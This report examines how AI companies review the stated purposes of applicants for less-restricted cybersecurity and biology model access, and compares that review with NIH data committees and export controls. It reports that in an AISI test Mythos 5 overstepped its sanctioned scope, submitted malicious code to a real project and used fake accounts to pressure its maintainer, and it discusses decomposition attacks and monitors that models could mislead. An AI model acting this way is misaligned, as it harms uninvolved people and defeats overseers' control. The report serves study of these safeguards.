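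The testers could write a harmless imitation that encrypts only dummy files they have created for the exercise. This is much safer, but the code would look very like real ransomware, and a classifier might block both the code and a mock ransom note. A better plan is to leave a plain text file on every computer that ransomware could have reached. The model can help plan the exercise, write rules for detecting an attack and study the logs afterwards. To check the backups, the law firm can delete a test copy of its files and see how long it takes to restore them. The firm would learn most of what it wanted to know without anyone writing ransomware.

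Finally, suppose a shoe retailer wants to know whether its website can handle a big sale. Its engineers can run a load test, which sends artificial traffic to the site and measures when it slows down. Raising the traffic gradually and stopping when pages take too long to load is routine software work, and nothing in either AI company's rules suggests that it needs approval.

If the retailer instead asks for a tool that sends traffic from thousands of addresses, disguises it as real shoppers and keeps going after the site has crashed, it is effectively asking for a denial-of-service attack. Because the retailer owns the site, the exemption in Anthropic's Usage Policy might cover the test, but Anthropic bans denial-of-service attacks in every access tier, so approval wouldn't help. OpenAI's newer definition is more lenient if the retailer and its hosting provider have both agreed, although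 the model may still refuse. OpenAI's terms for governments ban such attacks outright, which would rule out the same request from a government website team.

The retailer would do better to change the test than to defend its purpose. It could cap the traffic, send it from known addresses and stop at the first sign of failure. A reviewer could then see that the test isn't meant to bring the site down, which matters more here than the reason for running it.

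### Why a strong application can still meet a refusal

A model may still refuse an approved user's request because an administrator has not switched the access on or the user has signed in to the wrong account. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, the Daybreak setting is off by default, and every request gets the standard safeguards until the user turns it on.

Other blocks happen because the reviewer and the classifier check different things. The reviewer reads the statement of intended use once and chooses a tier. The classifier then checks each exchange for signs of activity that the tier doesn't allow. Neither company says its classifiers consider what the applicant wrote, and Anthropic says it adjusts its safeguards by tier. Two firms in the same tier therefore probably meet the same blocks, even if one wrote a far better application.

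Classifiers also sometimes block permitted work by mistake, and Anthropic tells approved users to expect this while it refines the safeguards. OpenAI warns that some safeguards can still apply under Daybreak Red. Approval for security work does not change safeguards in other fields, such as biology.

Being precise helps a user challenge a mistaken block. In its September email, Anthropic invited users to send details of suspected errors and said its team would review the block. OpenAI asks for the exact message and a brief description of the task, with sensitive parts removed. A user has a good case if they can show that the blocked request was for a patch test and that the tier covers patch tests.

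A precise description doesn't help an applicant who proposes a banned activity, because the ban applies regardless of who owns the system, who agreed to the test or what the test will produce. If a firm writes that it will release working ransomware on 400 computers belonging to a named client, on a named weekend, with the managing partner's signature attached, those details make the application easier to refuse, because they show the reviewer that the plan is both genuine and prohibited.

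This gives applicants a reason to be vague about work that might cross a line. A firm that writes "adversary emulation" may get its tier and then be blocked in the middle of a paid job. If it mentions the ransomware when it applies, it finds out before it has promised the client anything. Anthropic and OpenAI could encourage applicants to disclose such work by saying that they will refuse the banned part of a request without holding it against the rest, but neither has published such a rule.

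### What the CyScenarioBench test measured

In Anthropic's CyScenarioBench test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed four of 50 trials under Defense Access, where safeguards blocked the rest. It completed 34 under Red Team Access, where safeguards blocked none. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6 per cent of the time with no safeguards.

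The success rate under Red Team Access was 68 per cent, so at that tier the safeguards made no visible difference to this kind of work. Defense Access reduced it to 8 per cent, or four successes. Those four matter because individuals can get Defense Access without the professional evidence that red teams have to supply. Anthropic's blocks at that tier make a complete attack much harder but don't rule it out. In attempts "blocked at some point", the model may also have finished several useful steps before the classifier stopped it.

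With only 50 trials, zero blocks would be compatible with a true block rate of nearly 6 per cent, even if the trials were independent. The uncertainty is greater if repeated attempts at the same challenge tend to have the same result. A score of 67.6 per cent isn't possible in 50 trials, so Anthropic must have calculated the comparison figure from a different number of attempts or in some other way.

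The test is good evidence that the tiers separate defensive work from offensive work, but it doesn't show whether the universal prohibitions work. Published accounts of the benchmark don't mention extortion, denial of service or the destruction of data. Red Team Access blocked none of the challenges, which would be a failure if some of them involved those activities, but would reveal nothing about the bans if none did. To test the bans, Anthropic would have to mix requests that every tier should refuse with similar-looking permitted ones, then count how many the model wrongly allowed and wrongly refused.

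ETV Bharat treats the result without safeguards as representing Specialized Access, the top tier. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that some bans apply in every tier, unless the company relies on contracts and monitoring to enforce them in that tier. Help Net Security describes Specialized Access as having the fewest blocks, which suggests that a few remain.

### A proposal to unlock one category at a time

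The 2025 paper *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes dividing the adjustable class more finely than either company does. With help from experts, a developer would sort sensitive material by field and level of risk, then decide what a user must prove to unlock each category, with stricter checks for higher risks. In the paper's example from biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

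The system would classify what the model is about to write, check whether the user has the right credential, and choose a response. If it classified the material as restricted with high confidence, it would refuse users without the credential and tell them which one they need. In a borderline case, it might allow the answer but keep more detailed records or add a safety review. Anthropic and OpenAI could also tell blocked users which credential they need, because those users now often have to work out whether the block is a mistake, a limit of their tier or a universal prohibition.

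The paper's main argument for refusing uncertain requests by default is that this protects against what it calls decomposition attacks. A model may refuse a plainly harmful question but answer a series of innocent-looking ones that together provide the same information. If the smaller questions also require a credential, clever wording does little to help an attacker.

The defence works less well for ransomware. A patient user could ask for a program that lists files, then one that encrypts a file, then one that displays a message. Programmers need all of these for ordinary work, and no company could demand a certificate from everyone who wants to encrypt a file. The paper concedes that some harmful knowledge may break down into parts that are all essential for harmless purposes. In those cases, how well a universal prohibition works depends on how well the company can tell what the parts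 are for.

The paper considers three ways to build such a system. A developer could train a separate model for each set of permissions, but would soon have dozens to maintain. It could keep sensitive knowledge in separate modules inside one model, a method nobody has tested for this purpose. Or it could run classifiers alongside the model. Anthropic uses classifiers, and OpenAI has trained a few specialised models. Both companies keep their systems manageable by granting permissions in large bundles, so a team that needs to develop one kind of exploit gets permission for all red team work.

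With smaller categories, a reviewer could unlock only what the applicant's stated use requires. But the paper's scheme checks only who is asking, even though it starts from the premise that the harm in a request also depends on why they are asking, so a certified expert with bad intentions would pass. The scheme is also untested. The paper estimates that even a crude version, which would require verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries to Claude. It gives no such figure for cybersecurity, where the share could be much higher because so much sensitive work resembles ordinary programming.

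### Attacks on widely used cryptography

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced a restriction that doesn't clearly belong to any of the three classes. The companies said they were strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

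The statement includes no exception for approved users and no way to apply for one, but it doesn't rule one out. It is therefore unclear whether the restriction applies to everyone or can be lifted under rules the companies haven't published. Anthropic's Specialized Access covers research into the most severe techniques, which could include breaking a cipher, but Anthropic hasn't said that it does.

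Some people evidently have an exception, since the companies' staff can hardly measure how well a model attacks cryptography if it always refuses to try. The companies defended testing their own models' cryptographic abilities, arguing that a system becomes trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break it. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) notes that they appeared to be continuing the tests despite a reported request from the US National Security Agency to suspend them.

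A ban based on permission would be little use here, because a mathematician who attacks a cipher on their own laptop isn't entering anyone else's system, and nobody owns the cipher the way a company owns a server. Yet a successful attack could expose the messages and payments of everyone who relies on the cipher. The companies therefore have to define the restriction by technique, and its scope depends mostly on the words "new" and "widely used". A student who reproduces a textbook attack on an obsolete cipher seems to fall outside it, as does a programmer checking whether their own app uses a sound cipher correctly.

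Academic cryptographers are in a worse position, because they test whether widely used systems are safe by trying to break them. A cryptographer could name the cipher, the method, the computer and the plan for disclosing any weakness, and still have no way of knowing whether either company would consider the request.

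## How an approved use is enforced afterwards

After an AI company approves an applicant, the stated purpose limits what the customer may do. In a September 2026 approval email, Anthropic told one organisation that the change to its safeguards was "limited to the use cases you described in your submission". Anthropic could revoke or narrow the change if the organisation's activity fell outside those uses. But the safeguards changed for whole categories of work, so the model would probably help with more than the organisation had permission to do.

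Suppose the ticket seller that asked for help validating bug reports later decides to attack its own office network as an exercise. It means no harm, but it never described this work. Anthropic could narrow the seller's access under the wording of the September email. Anthropic says on its current help page that it may narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. The page doesn't mention the uses an applicant described, though the programme terms that applicants accept may.

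OpenAI's August 2026 terms made the application part of the contract. Under those terms, the office exercise would probably have been an acceptable use, but the ticket seller's answers would no longer have been accurate. Failing to report that in writing was a material breach, as was giving a false answer. Under one clause, customers were to report "material changes", but under the next, failing to report any changed information was a breach. Read strictly, the second clause could apply to a new contact person.

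The duty to report changes fell mainly on applicants who had described their planned use precisely, because a company that had written only "we do security research" would have had nothing to update. OpenAI also required customers to tell it immediately if they suspected that someone was using the access for an unapproved purpose.

### Limits built into accounts

A contract helps only once someone discovers that a customer has broken it, so both companies also build limits into their software. Many of these limits apply to a workspace or project, a separate area of a customer's account with its own users and settings.

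| Control | How it works | Departure it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for one account | Anthropic approves one organisation; OpenAI approves a named organisation, workspace or project | Use by a sister company or in a project that serves customers |
| Access off at first | On most business accounts, an administrator chooses who gets it | Use by employees who don't do security work |
| Seat limits and named teams | Anthropic caps the number of users at its two higher tiers and restricts them to the team in the application | Access spreading through a company |
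| Key and device rules | Short-lived credentials, physical security keys, company-controlled devices | Use by someone who has stolen a password or key |
| Retention and monitoring | Automated systems search stored activity for misuse, and people review some of what they flag | A harmful project spread over many requests |
| Narrowing, suspension and indemnity | The AI company reduces or ends access, or makes the customer pay for claims | Any departure that someone has discovered |

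Neither company lets a business switch on its special access in the default workspace or project of an API account. This makes it less likely that a team will build an ordinary product on the approved access by accident. OpenAI also requires software that calls its models directly to specify the access level in each request. Otherwise, the model applies the standard safeguards.

Smaller customers get less protection from these settings, because on Anthropic's Team plan even the ticket seller's accountants would have access.

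A customer that exceeds its seat limit in Anthropic's developer console loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Every administrator takes up a seat, so a firm with 70 testers and six other administrators would exceed the 75 seats of Red Team Access by one. The seat count doesn't show whether a seat is used by a tester or by someone in sales.

The rules on credentials mostly protect against outsiders. Red Team Access and Specialized Access customers must turn off ordinary API keys in the console. By default, OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list, so someone who stole credentials would also have to get into the customer's network.

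OpenAI can withdraw an individual user's approval if they turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying physical key on the account. A user who restores these settings still has to repeat the identity check to regain access, and may not be approved again.

OpenAI's account controls are much better at enforcing who uses the model, and from where, than what they use it for. OpenAI can automatically detect a missing security key, but it has no equally simple way to detect that a researcher has switched from testing their own laptop to testing a stranger's server.

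### Monitoring and zero data retention

An AI company often has to look at many requests together to judge what a customer is doing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Each variation might look like an odd but harmless question. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be hard to recognise from one exchange.

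Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, for 30 days. Its staff can't read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

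The Cyber Verification Program requires data retention for all its models, with a few exemptions. OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, which may include prompts and responses. Approval for Daybreak doesn't change a customer's retention settings.

Many of the organisations with the best reasons to seek access find it difficult to let the AI company keep records of their use. Banks, hospitals and law firms hold information that they can't freely let a supplier store or read, and some have arranged zero data retention, under which the AI company keeps no record of prompts and outputs. Security work adds another risk, because the prompts may describe flaws that the customer hasn't fixed yet, which someone who stole the records could use to break in.

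In July, Anthropic told API customers with zero data retention to set up a separate workspace with retention turned on if they wanted to join the programme. This let them keep zero retention for their other work, but it didn't help a bank that wasn't allowed to let Anthropic store its security data.

Both companies have since proposed ways to monitor activity without holding readable copies of it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August. For customers with zero data retention, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If these systems find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

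Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's system with Anthropic's 30-day rule. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced its own system, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can store their activity data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities. Warnings go to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to review them.

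Warning the customer works well if one employee has gone beyond the approved use, since the employer can ask what the employee was doing and stop it. It works badly if the customer itself lied in its application, because the warning then goes to the people responsible. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say whether the company also receives an alert that would let it suspend such a customer. OpenAI does receive one, but its staff can't read the content to check whether the alert was a mistake. An honest customer that wants to appeal may therefore have to share some of the data it was trying to keep private.

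OpenAI's system is further along. By November, OpenAI listed it as an option for API customers that set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. Projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention generally have to use this system. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was still not generally available in early December. Until it is, Anthropic lets organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models use the programme without data retention, but only for internal work. Only exempt organisations can use the programme through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that doesn't yet support the human review of flags that Anthropic normally requires.

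OpenAI can also end zero data retention on particular models for a particular customer if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep the content its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI promises to give the customer written notice before making this change. The notice is fair to an honest bank, which can move its sensitive work elsewhere, but it also warns a dishonest customer to stop.

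### Permission that a classifier can't see

Authorisation for a penetration test is usually recorded in a contract or an email. A classifier's input includes the request and perhaps the code, but seldom that contract or email. Even if a user pastes in a signed letter, the classifier can't contact the signatory to verify it.

Approved work can still be blocked. OpenAI distinguishes refusals by the model from safety measures in the surrounding system, which may block a request, slow it down or send it to a different model. One reason it gives is that a request may be too ambiguous to complete safely. A change of model could affect the result of a test, since a weaker replacement may miss a flaw that the approved model would have found. OpenAI may show a message when it switches models, but during an automated overnight scan it might go unread until morning.

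The opposite error is harder to notice. A tester who mistypes one digit of a network address may send the model to a stranger's server, and the request otherwise looks the same as the one the client approved.

A named target in the application would help a human reviewer notice some of these cases, but it goes out of date quickly for a testing firm with a new client every week. The firm is better placed to check, since it could load each client's approved addresses into its testing software and have the software reject all others.

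### The customer's own controls

Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control* that "Vendor admission is not enterprise readiness for cyber AI". Admission allows a company to use a model, but it doesn't settle which employees need access, who approves each test or what happens when the model makes a mistake. The AI company reviews an application only occasionally, while a manager at the admitted company can check whether today's test has permission.

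Anthropic advises customers to treat access like any other privileged access and not to give it to employees who don't do security work. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

To be admitted, applicants have to attest to some internal controls, but an attestation doesn't show that the controls work on the day of a test.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm that receives the warnings must also find people to deal with them. A large bank already has a team for this, but a firm with four employees might be better off letting Anthropic store the data and review the flags, provided its clients agree.

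### When the model leaves the approved boundary

A model may act outside the approved use even when the customer keeps to it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found in July 2026 that this had happened in its own testing. In 122 test runs, it had asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs.

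Nine of the 10 runs involved Claude Mythos 5, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were careful.

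AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It hadn't told the models to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, faulty instructions led the model to conclude that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task. But Mythos 5 also went beyond it in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) likewise noted that the safeguards on the company's general-release models had been off, and counted unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. Anthropic also replayed the incident from partway through. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

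*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model would have stopped if it had been better informed. AISI's researchers continued the task in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. When the researchers asked directly, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it attacked in every sample when they let it continue the task, even with all 16 additions.

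The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, but it still attacked in three of 25 samples. An organisation would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where the model might follow it more reliably. Even so, a customer can't assume that a model will keep to a scope just because the scope is written down or the model describes it correctly when asked.

Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. One of them was Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic now offers to approved customers. Claude Opus 5.5 made no attacks in this experiment, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this was partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test.

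The two bodies' accounts leave some doubt about how well monitoring would catch such behaviour. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Anthropic believes its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident, in which one of the company's monitors would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did. The model had wrongly justified its actions in its reasoning, which could have misled the monitor. Both statements may be true, since they concern different incidents and perhaps different systems.

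AISI's figures come from one challenge under unusually permissive conditions, so they don't show how often a customer's model would do the same. Defense Access keeps most of the safeguards that AISI switched off. Red Team Access is closer to AISI's conditions, since its safeguards blocked none of the attempts in Anthropic's CyScenarioBench test.

AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The ticket seller's staging copy partly does this, because it can't connect to the live service or the card processor. But if the copy can reach the rest of the internet, the model could still harm someone uninvolved in the test. Anthropic requires limits on outbound connections for Red Team Access but leaves them to the customer for Defense Access.

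A customer might also be liable for what the model did. Under its August terms, OpenAI held customers responsible for all activity under their approved credentials, with no exception for a model that acted against instructions. Customers also had to report any suspected unapproved use immediately, which they could do only if someone was monitoring the activity. In AISI's test, the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but AISI didn't notice them until 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system.

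## What other review systems show about judging a stated purpose

Anthropic and OpenAI have not published how many security applicants they refuse or how often an approved customer turns out to have lied. Other review systems have clearer rules and, in some cases, a longer record. The two companies also judge the purposes of biologists who want fuller help from their models. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) decide which scientists may use genetic data from volunteers. Exporters have to consider what a foreign buyer will do with sensitive goods. When OpenAI first sold access to its language models, it asked developers to describe each app before launching it.

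### OpenAI's biology programmes

AI companies restrict the use of their models in biology for much the same reason as in cybersecurity. Anthropic says that vaccine research often uses the same methods as work on harmful pathogens (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). A question about how a virus enters human cells could come from either.

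OpenAI has separate application forms for its general models and for GPT-Rosalind, a specialised biology model. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the general models. An organisation must prove its identity and show that its research purpose is consistent with its mission.

A reviewer can compare the stated purpose with the organization's mission. A children's hospital that wants to study inherited heart disease can point to years of patient care and published research. If a property developer applied to grow viruses, even a reviewer with no training in virology could see that the purpose didn't fit the organization's work.

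A start-up can offer less evidence of its purpose, because its mission statement may be new. An established institution's mission can itself be a concern. Leong describes a user affiliated with a military research institute who wanted help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible.

Under the terms on the biology form, customers may use the programme only for beneficial research that their institution has authorised and that their approved application describes. OpenAI's examples include vaccine development, genomics, public-health work and biosafety. The list is broad enough to cover most of the life sciences, so in practice the limit is what the applicant wrote in the application.

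Suppose a laboratory gets access to develop a diagnostic test for malaria and later decides to work on a malaria vaccine. Both activities are on OpenAI's list, but the laboratory described only the first. Like security customers under the August 2026 terms, it has to report the change in writing. The terms do not specify whether that is enough to extend the approval, so a cautious laboratory would wait for an answer. If it had originally described its work as "infectious disease research", it could probably start on the vaccine without waiting.

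The requirement for institutional authorisation also brings in someone other than the scientist. The person who signs the form must confirm that the organisation has given all the internal approvals it requires. A university might already have a biosafety committee that knows the laboratory and its equipment. But OpenAI does not define the authorisation, so a small company's only approval might come from the founder who wants to do the research.

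### When the model refuses less

For GPT-Rosalind, the applicant must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit. OpenAI's *Request access* also asks for a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by staff, and a named person responsible for safety. The applicant's organisation may give access only to people with a defined, approved need. After submitting the form, the applicant goes through a government ID check and provides basic business information.

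The stated purpose matters more here because the model itself provides less protection. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company trained this version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies mainly on controlling who gets access. OpenAI does not run the automated monitors that would block potentially unsafe answers as the model writes them, but it does train the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon.

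That ban applies to every customer, but it depends partly on the model detecting malice, and a dishonest scientist who has passed the review is unlikely to mention a weapon. Under Anthropic's Defense Access, by comparison, a classifier can still block an approved customer's request. OpenAI therefore has more reason to examine a biologist's purpose in advance.

OpenAI reviews whether the applicant has a legitimate mission, a "credible use case", suitable governance and the ability to control access. It does not define "credible", but the word suggests checking whether the applicant could do the proposed work, as well as whether the work would be beneficial. For example, a two-person company might propose to cure a rare disease without having a laboratory or anyone trained to run one. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening. Government bodies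 have a separate route for approved work in areas such as public-health preparedness and biodefence.

After approval, OpenAI looks for use that is "materially inconsistent with the customer's approved purpose". It draws on automated classifiers, unusual account activity, information from the customer and, where available, specialists who review high-risk work. When research could be harmless or dangerous, OpenAI considers whether it still fits the approved use. It also watches for changes in a customer's use case or group of users.

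If a company says it designs cancer drugs, for example, repeated questions about how a respiratory virus spreads would stand out. OpenAI has not reported how often it finds such mismatches, so it is unclear how well comparing use with stated purpose works.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* covers selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. They must ask their account representative for an application. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls along with the intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons.

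### Anthropic's biology programme

Anthropic calls its biology access programme the Life Sciences Verification Program. When it released Fable 5.1 in early September, Anthropic said it had developed the programme with the US government and expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. Enrolment was open by November, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life sciences researchers to apply for advanced capabilities.

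Scientists who get access to Mythos 5.2 have to accept 30 days of data retention by default. Security customers who already have zero data retention get a temporary exception, but Anthropic does not mention one for biologists. That could be a problem for a hospital that wants to analyse patient data, even if nobody objects to its purpose.

Many researchers may not need special access. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent with its safeguards on. Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, scored 75.3 per cent. Anthropic attributes the gap of 0.7 percentage points to tasks where the safeguards intervened. Such a small gap suggests that the safeguards rarely interfere with this kind of research. The result is weaker evidence about specialised work such as protein design, for which Anthropic gives a score only for Mythos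 5.2.

Anthropic prohibits all users from modifying, designing or testing biological agents to "adjust or optimize" how deadly, transmissible or virulent they are. Read literally, this would cover weakening a virus for a vaccine, since that also adjusts its virulence. Anthropic presumably does not intend this, but the policy's weapons section has no exemption for authorised research like the one for security testing, so a vaccine laboratory should ask how Anthropic interprets the rule.

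Anthropic also reviews the purposes of scientists who apply for free use of its models through its AI for Science programme. Under the programme's rules, it scores each application and separately assesses whether the project could accelerate harmful uses of biology. In a related competition for research on rare diseases, Anthropic said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. Research proposals suit this kind of review because scientists already have to explain their question, method and expected result to get funding.

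Biology review is an imperfect guide to security review, mainly because the owner of a network can consent to an attack on it, but nobody can consent on everyone's behalf to an experiment that might start an epidemic. Biology reviewers therefore rely more on the institution that supervises the scientist, while a security reviewer can also ask whose system the applicant will test.

### How NIH committees compare a purpose with donors' consent

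NIH has a much longer record of judging stated purposes. In 2007 it set up the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) to share genetic and health data from research studies. Investigators remove names before submitting the data, but genetic data can still carry privacy risks, so researchers need approval to see individual participants' records.

The process begins with the forms that participants signed when they joined a study. Some agreed to almost any research, and others only to research on one disease. The institution that submits the data has to state these limits clearly. *Consent Codes* gives the example of participants who allowed only not-for-profit use. NIH keeps a library of standard phrases for such limits, including "not-for-profit use only". Within a study, dbGaP groups the data of participants whose consent imposes the same limits.

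A researcher submits a data access request with a statement of the planned research. A signing official at the researcher's institution usually reviews the request first, according to *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research*. An NIH data access committee then compares it with the limits on the dataset. If the committee approves, the researcher must agree to follow NIH's data-sharing policy and sometimes must sign another agreement. Users may not try to identify the people in the data, whatever their reason.

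Terra's *Expediting scientific discovery by streamlining data access with DUOS* describes the committee's task as deciding whether the intended use aligns with the permitted use. If participants agreed only to diabetes research, a proposal to study why some people with diabetes develop kidney disease would fit, but one to study the genetics of musical ability would not. The committee would need more detail to decide on a proposal for "genomic research", just as a security reviewer can do little with a stated purpose of "security research".

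The participants set the limits before the researcher applied, so the committee does not have to decide whether musical ability is worth studying. It can refuse a good project because the participants did not agree to it. An AI company, by contrast, often has to work out what its limits mean during the review, for example when it decides whether a use is "legitimate" or "beneficial".

By 2014, dbGaP had given 2,221 investigators access to data, according to *Data use under the NIH GWAS Data Sharing Policy and future directions* (2014). The system can handle many stated purposes, but this count does not show how strict the committees were, since it leaves out applicants they turned down and people who never applied because the data did not suit their project.

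### Can software match a purpose to a permitted use?

As requests to NIH grew, researchers at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre, built the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) to help committees compare a researcher's proposed use with the uses a dataset allows. DUOS relies on the Data Use Ontology, a fixed vocabulary for describing both. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, which develops standards for sharing genetic data, approved the vocabulary in 2019, according to *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets*.

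The vocabulary arranges uses in a hierarchy, and *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* explains how DUOS uses it. The code for health, medical or biomedical research sits beneath a broader one. A request for biomedical research matches a dataset with the broader code because the software treats the narrower use as part of the wider permission.

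The basic rule is that the requested use must be the same as the permitted use or fall within it. If participants agreed only to diabetes research, a request for biomedical research in general is too broad. Extra conditions, such as a ban on commercial use, need a separate check.

The best test of this approach is *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021). The researchers could express the limits on 118 of 123 datasets (96 per cent) from the Broad Institute's repository in the fixed vocabulary. They could also express all 52 of the research proposals they examined. DUOS then compared the proposals with the limits and reached the same decision as the human committee in every case.

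The software agreed with the committee on all 52 independent proposals, a strong result for a fixed vocabulary. But the sample was small, so the true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as about one in 18. The datasets also came from one institution. If nearly every proposal deserved approval, software that approved everything would have agreed with the committee almost as often. A harder test would include more proposals that committees had refused.

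The study measured whether the software and the committee made the same comparison, not whether the researchers told the truth. If someone asks for data to study diabetes but plans to use it for an insurance company, DUOS and the committee could both wrongly approve the request. One reason to have a signing official is that someone at the researcher's institution might notice that the project does not exist.

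Committee members seem to value software more for keeping records and making decisions consistent than for making the decisions. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* reports a survey in which 86 per cent saw better record-keeping as a benefit of using software and 71 per cent mentioned consistency. Only 29 per cent expected standard terms for permitted uses to reduce members' workload.

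*A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* found that every committee member interviewed rejected full automation. Some doubted that software could understand the ethical and cultural setting in which people had given their data. A proposal might match the wording of a consent form and still offend the community that took part. Some members asked researchers to clarify their purpose and explain why they needed a particular dataset.

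NIH appears to share that caution. *Facilitating Efficient and Compliant Data Access Management Through DUOS*, from NIH's genome research institute (NHGRI), describes DUOS as semi-automated and says NIH committees keep oversight. A proposed NIH policy would also set minimum requirements for calling access "controlled". According to CITI Program's summary, a database must authenticate requesters, review their requests before approval, and restrict sharing with institutions in countries of concern. A database would not qualify if it only registered users or gave them guidance they could ignore.

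An AI company could use a fixed vocabulary in its application form, asking applicants to choose a task, such as checking a patch, and a type of permission, such as owning the system. Software could compare those answers with what each tier allows and pass unusual cases to a person. Applicants would also see in advance which tier their work required. Similarly, genomic researchers can already use the Data Use Ontology to search for datasets that permit their kind of work before they apply.

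The vocabulary would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model. A dataset has one set of limits and can be used to answer only certain questions, while a customer with access to a model can keep asking for help with different tasks. In security, the closest equivalent to a donor's consent is the system owner's written permission or the published scope of a bug bounty programme. Each covers particular systems, so checking a testing firm with 50 clients would take 50 comparisons.

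### Export controls and the buyer's account

Governments have long asked buyers what they will do with goods that could be used in either a factory or a weapons programme. Under US export rules, licence applicants must identify the end user and the specific end use. One Commerce Department form asks the buyer to describe its business and say whether it will use the goods itself, build them into another product, or resell them. These choices are easier to check than a general promise of peaceful use. If a buyer said it would use a machine itself, for example, an inspector can visit its factory to see whether the machine is there.

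Commerce also publishes a list of red flags, which are signs that a buyer's account may be false. In a well-known example, a small bakery orders sophisticated computers. Other signs include offering cash for a very expensive item or turning down the installation and training that buyers normally want. Most of these signs depend on comparing the stated purpose with ordinary behaviour, so an exporter can notice them without knowing what the buyer intends.

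An exporter can generally rely on what a customer says unless there is a red flag, which it must investigate. It is not allowed to avoid bad news by telling its sales staff not to ask questions. This standard is less demanding than Anthropic's review of a red team, which requires evidence even when nothing seems wrong. It suits a seller that ships thousands of ordinary items, but it gives little protection against a buyer who has prepared a plausible story.

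The closest parallel to access rules for restricted cybersecurity models is an export exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. Since 2022, it has let companies export certain hacking and surveillance tools without a licence. Exporters cannot use the exception if they know or have reason to know that someone will use the tool to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system without authorisation. It also excludes some destinations and many government buyers, so a legitimate purpose is not always enough.

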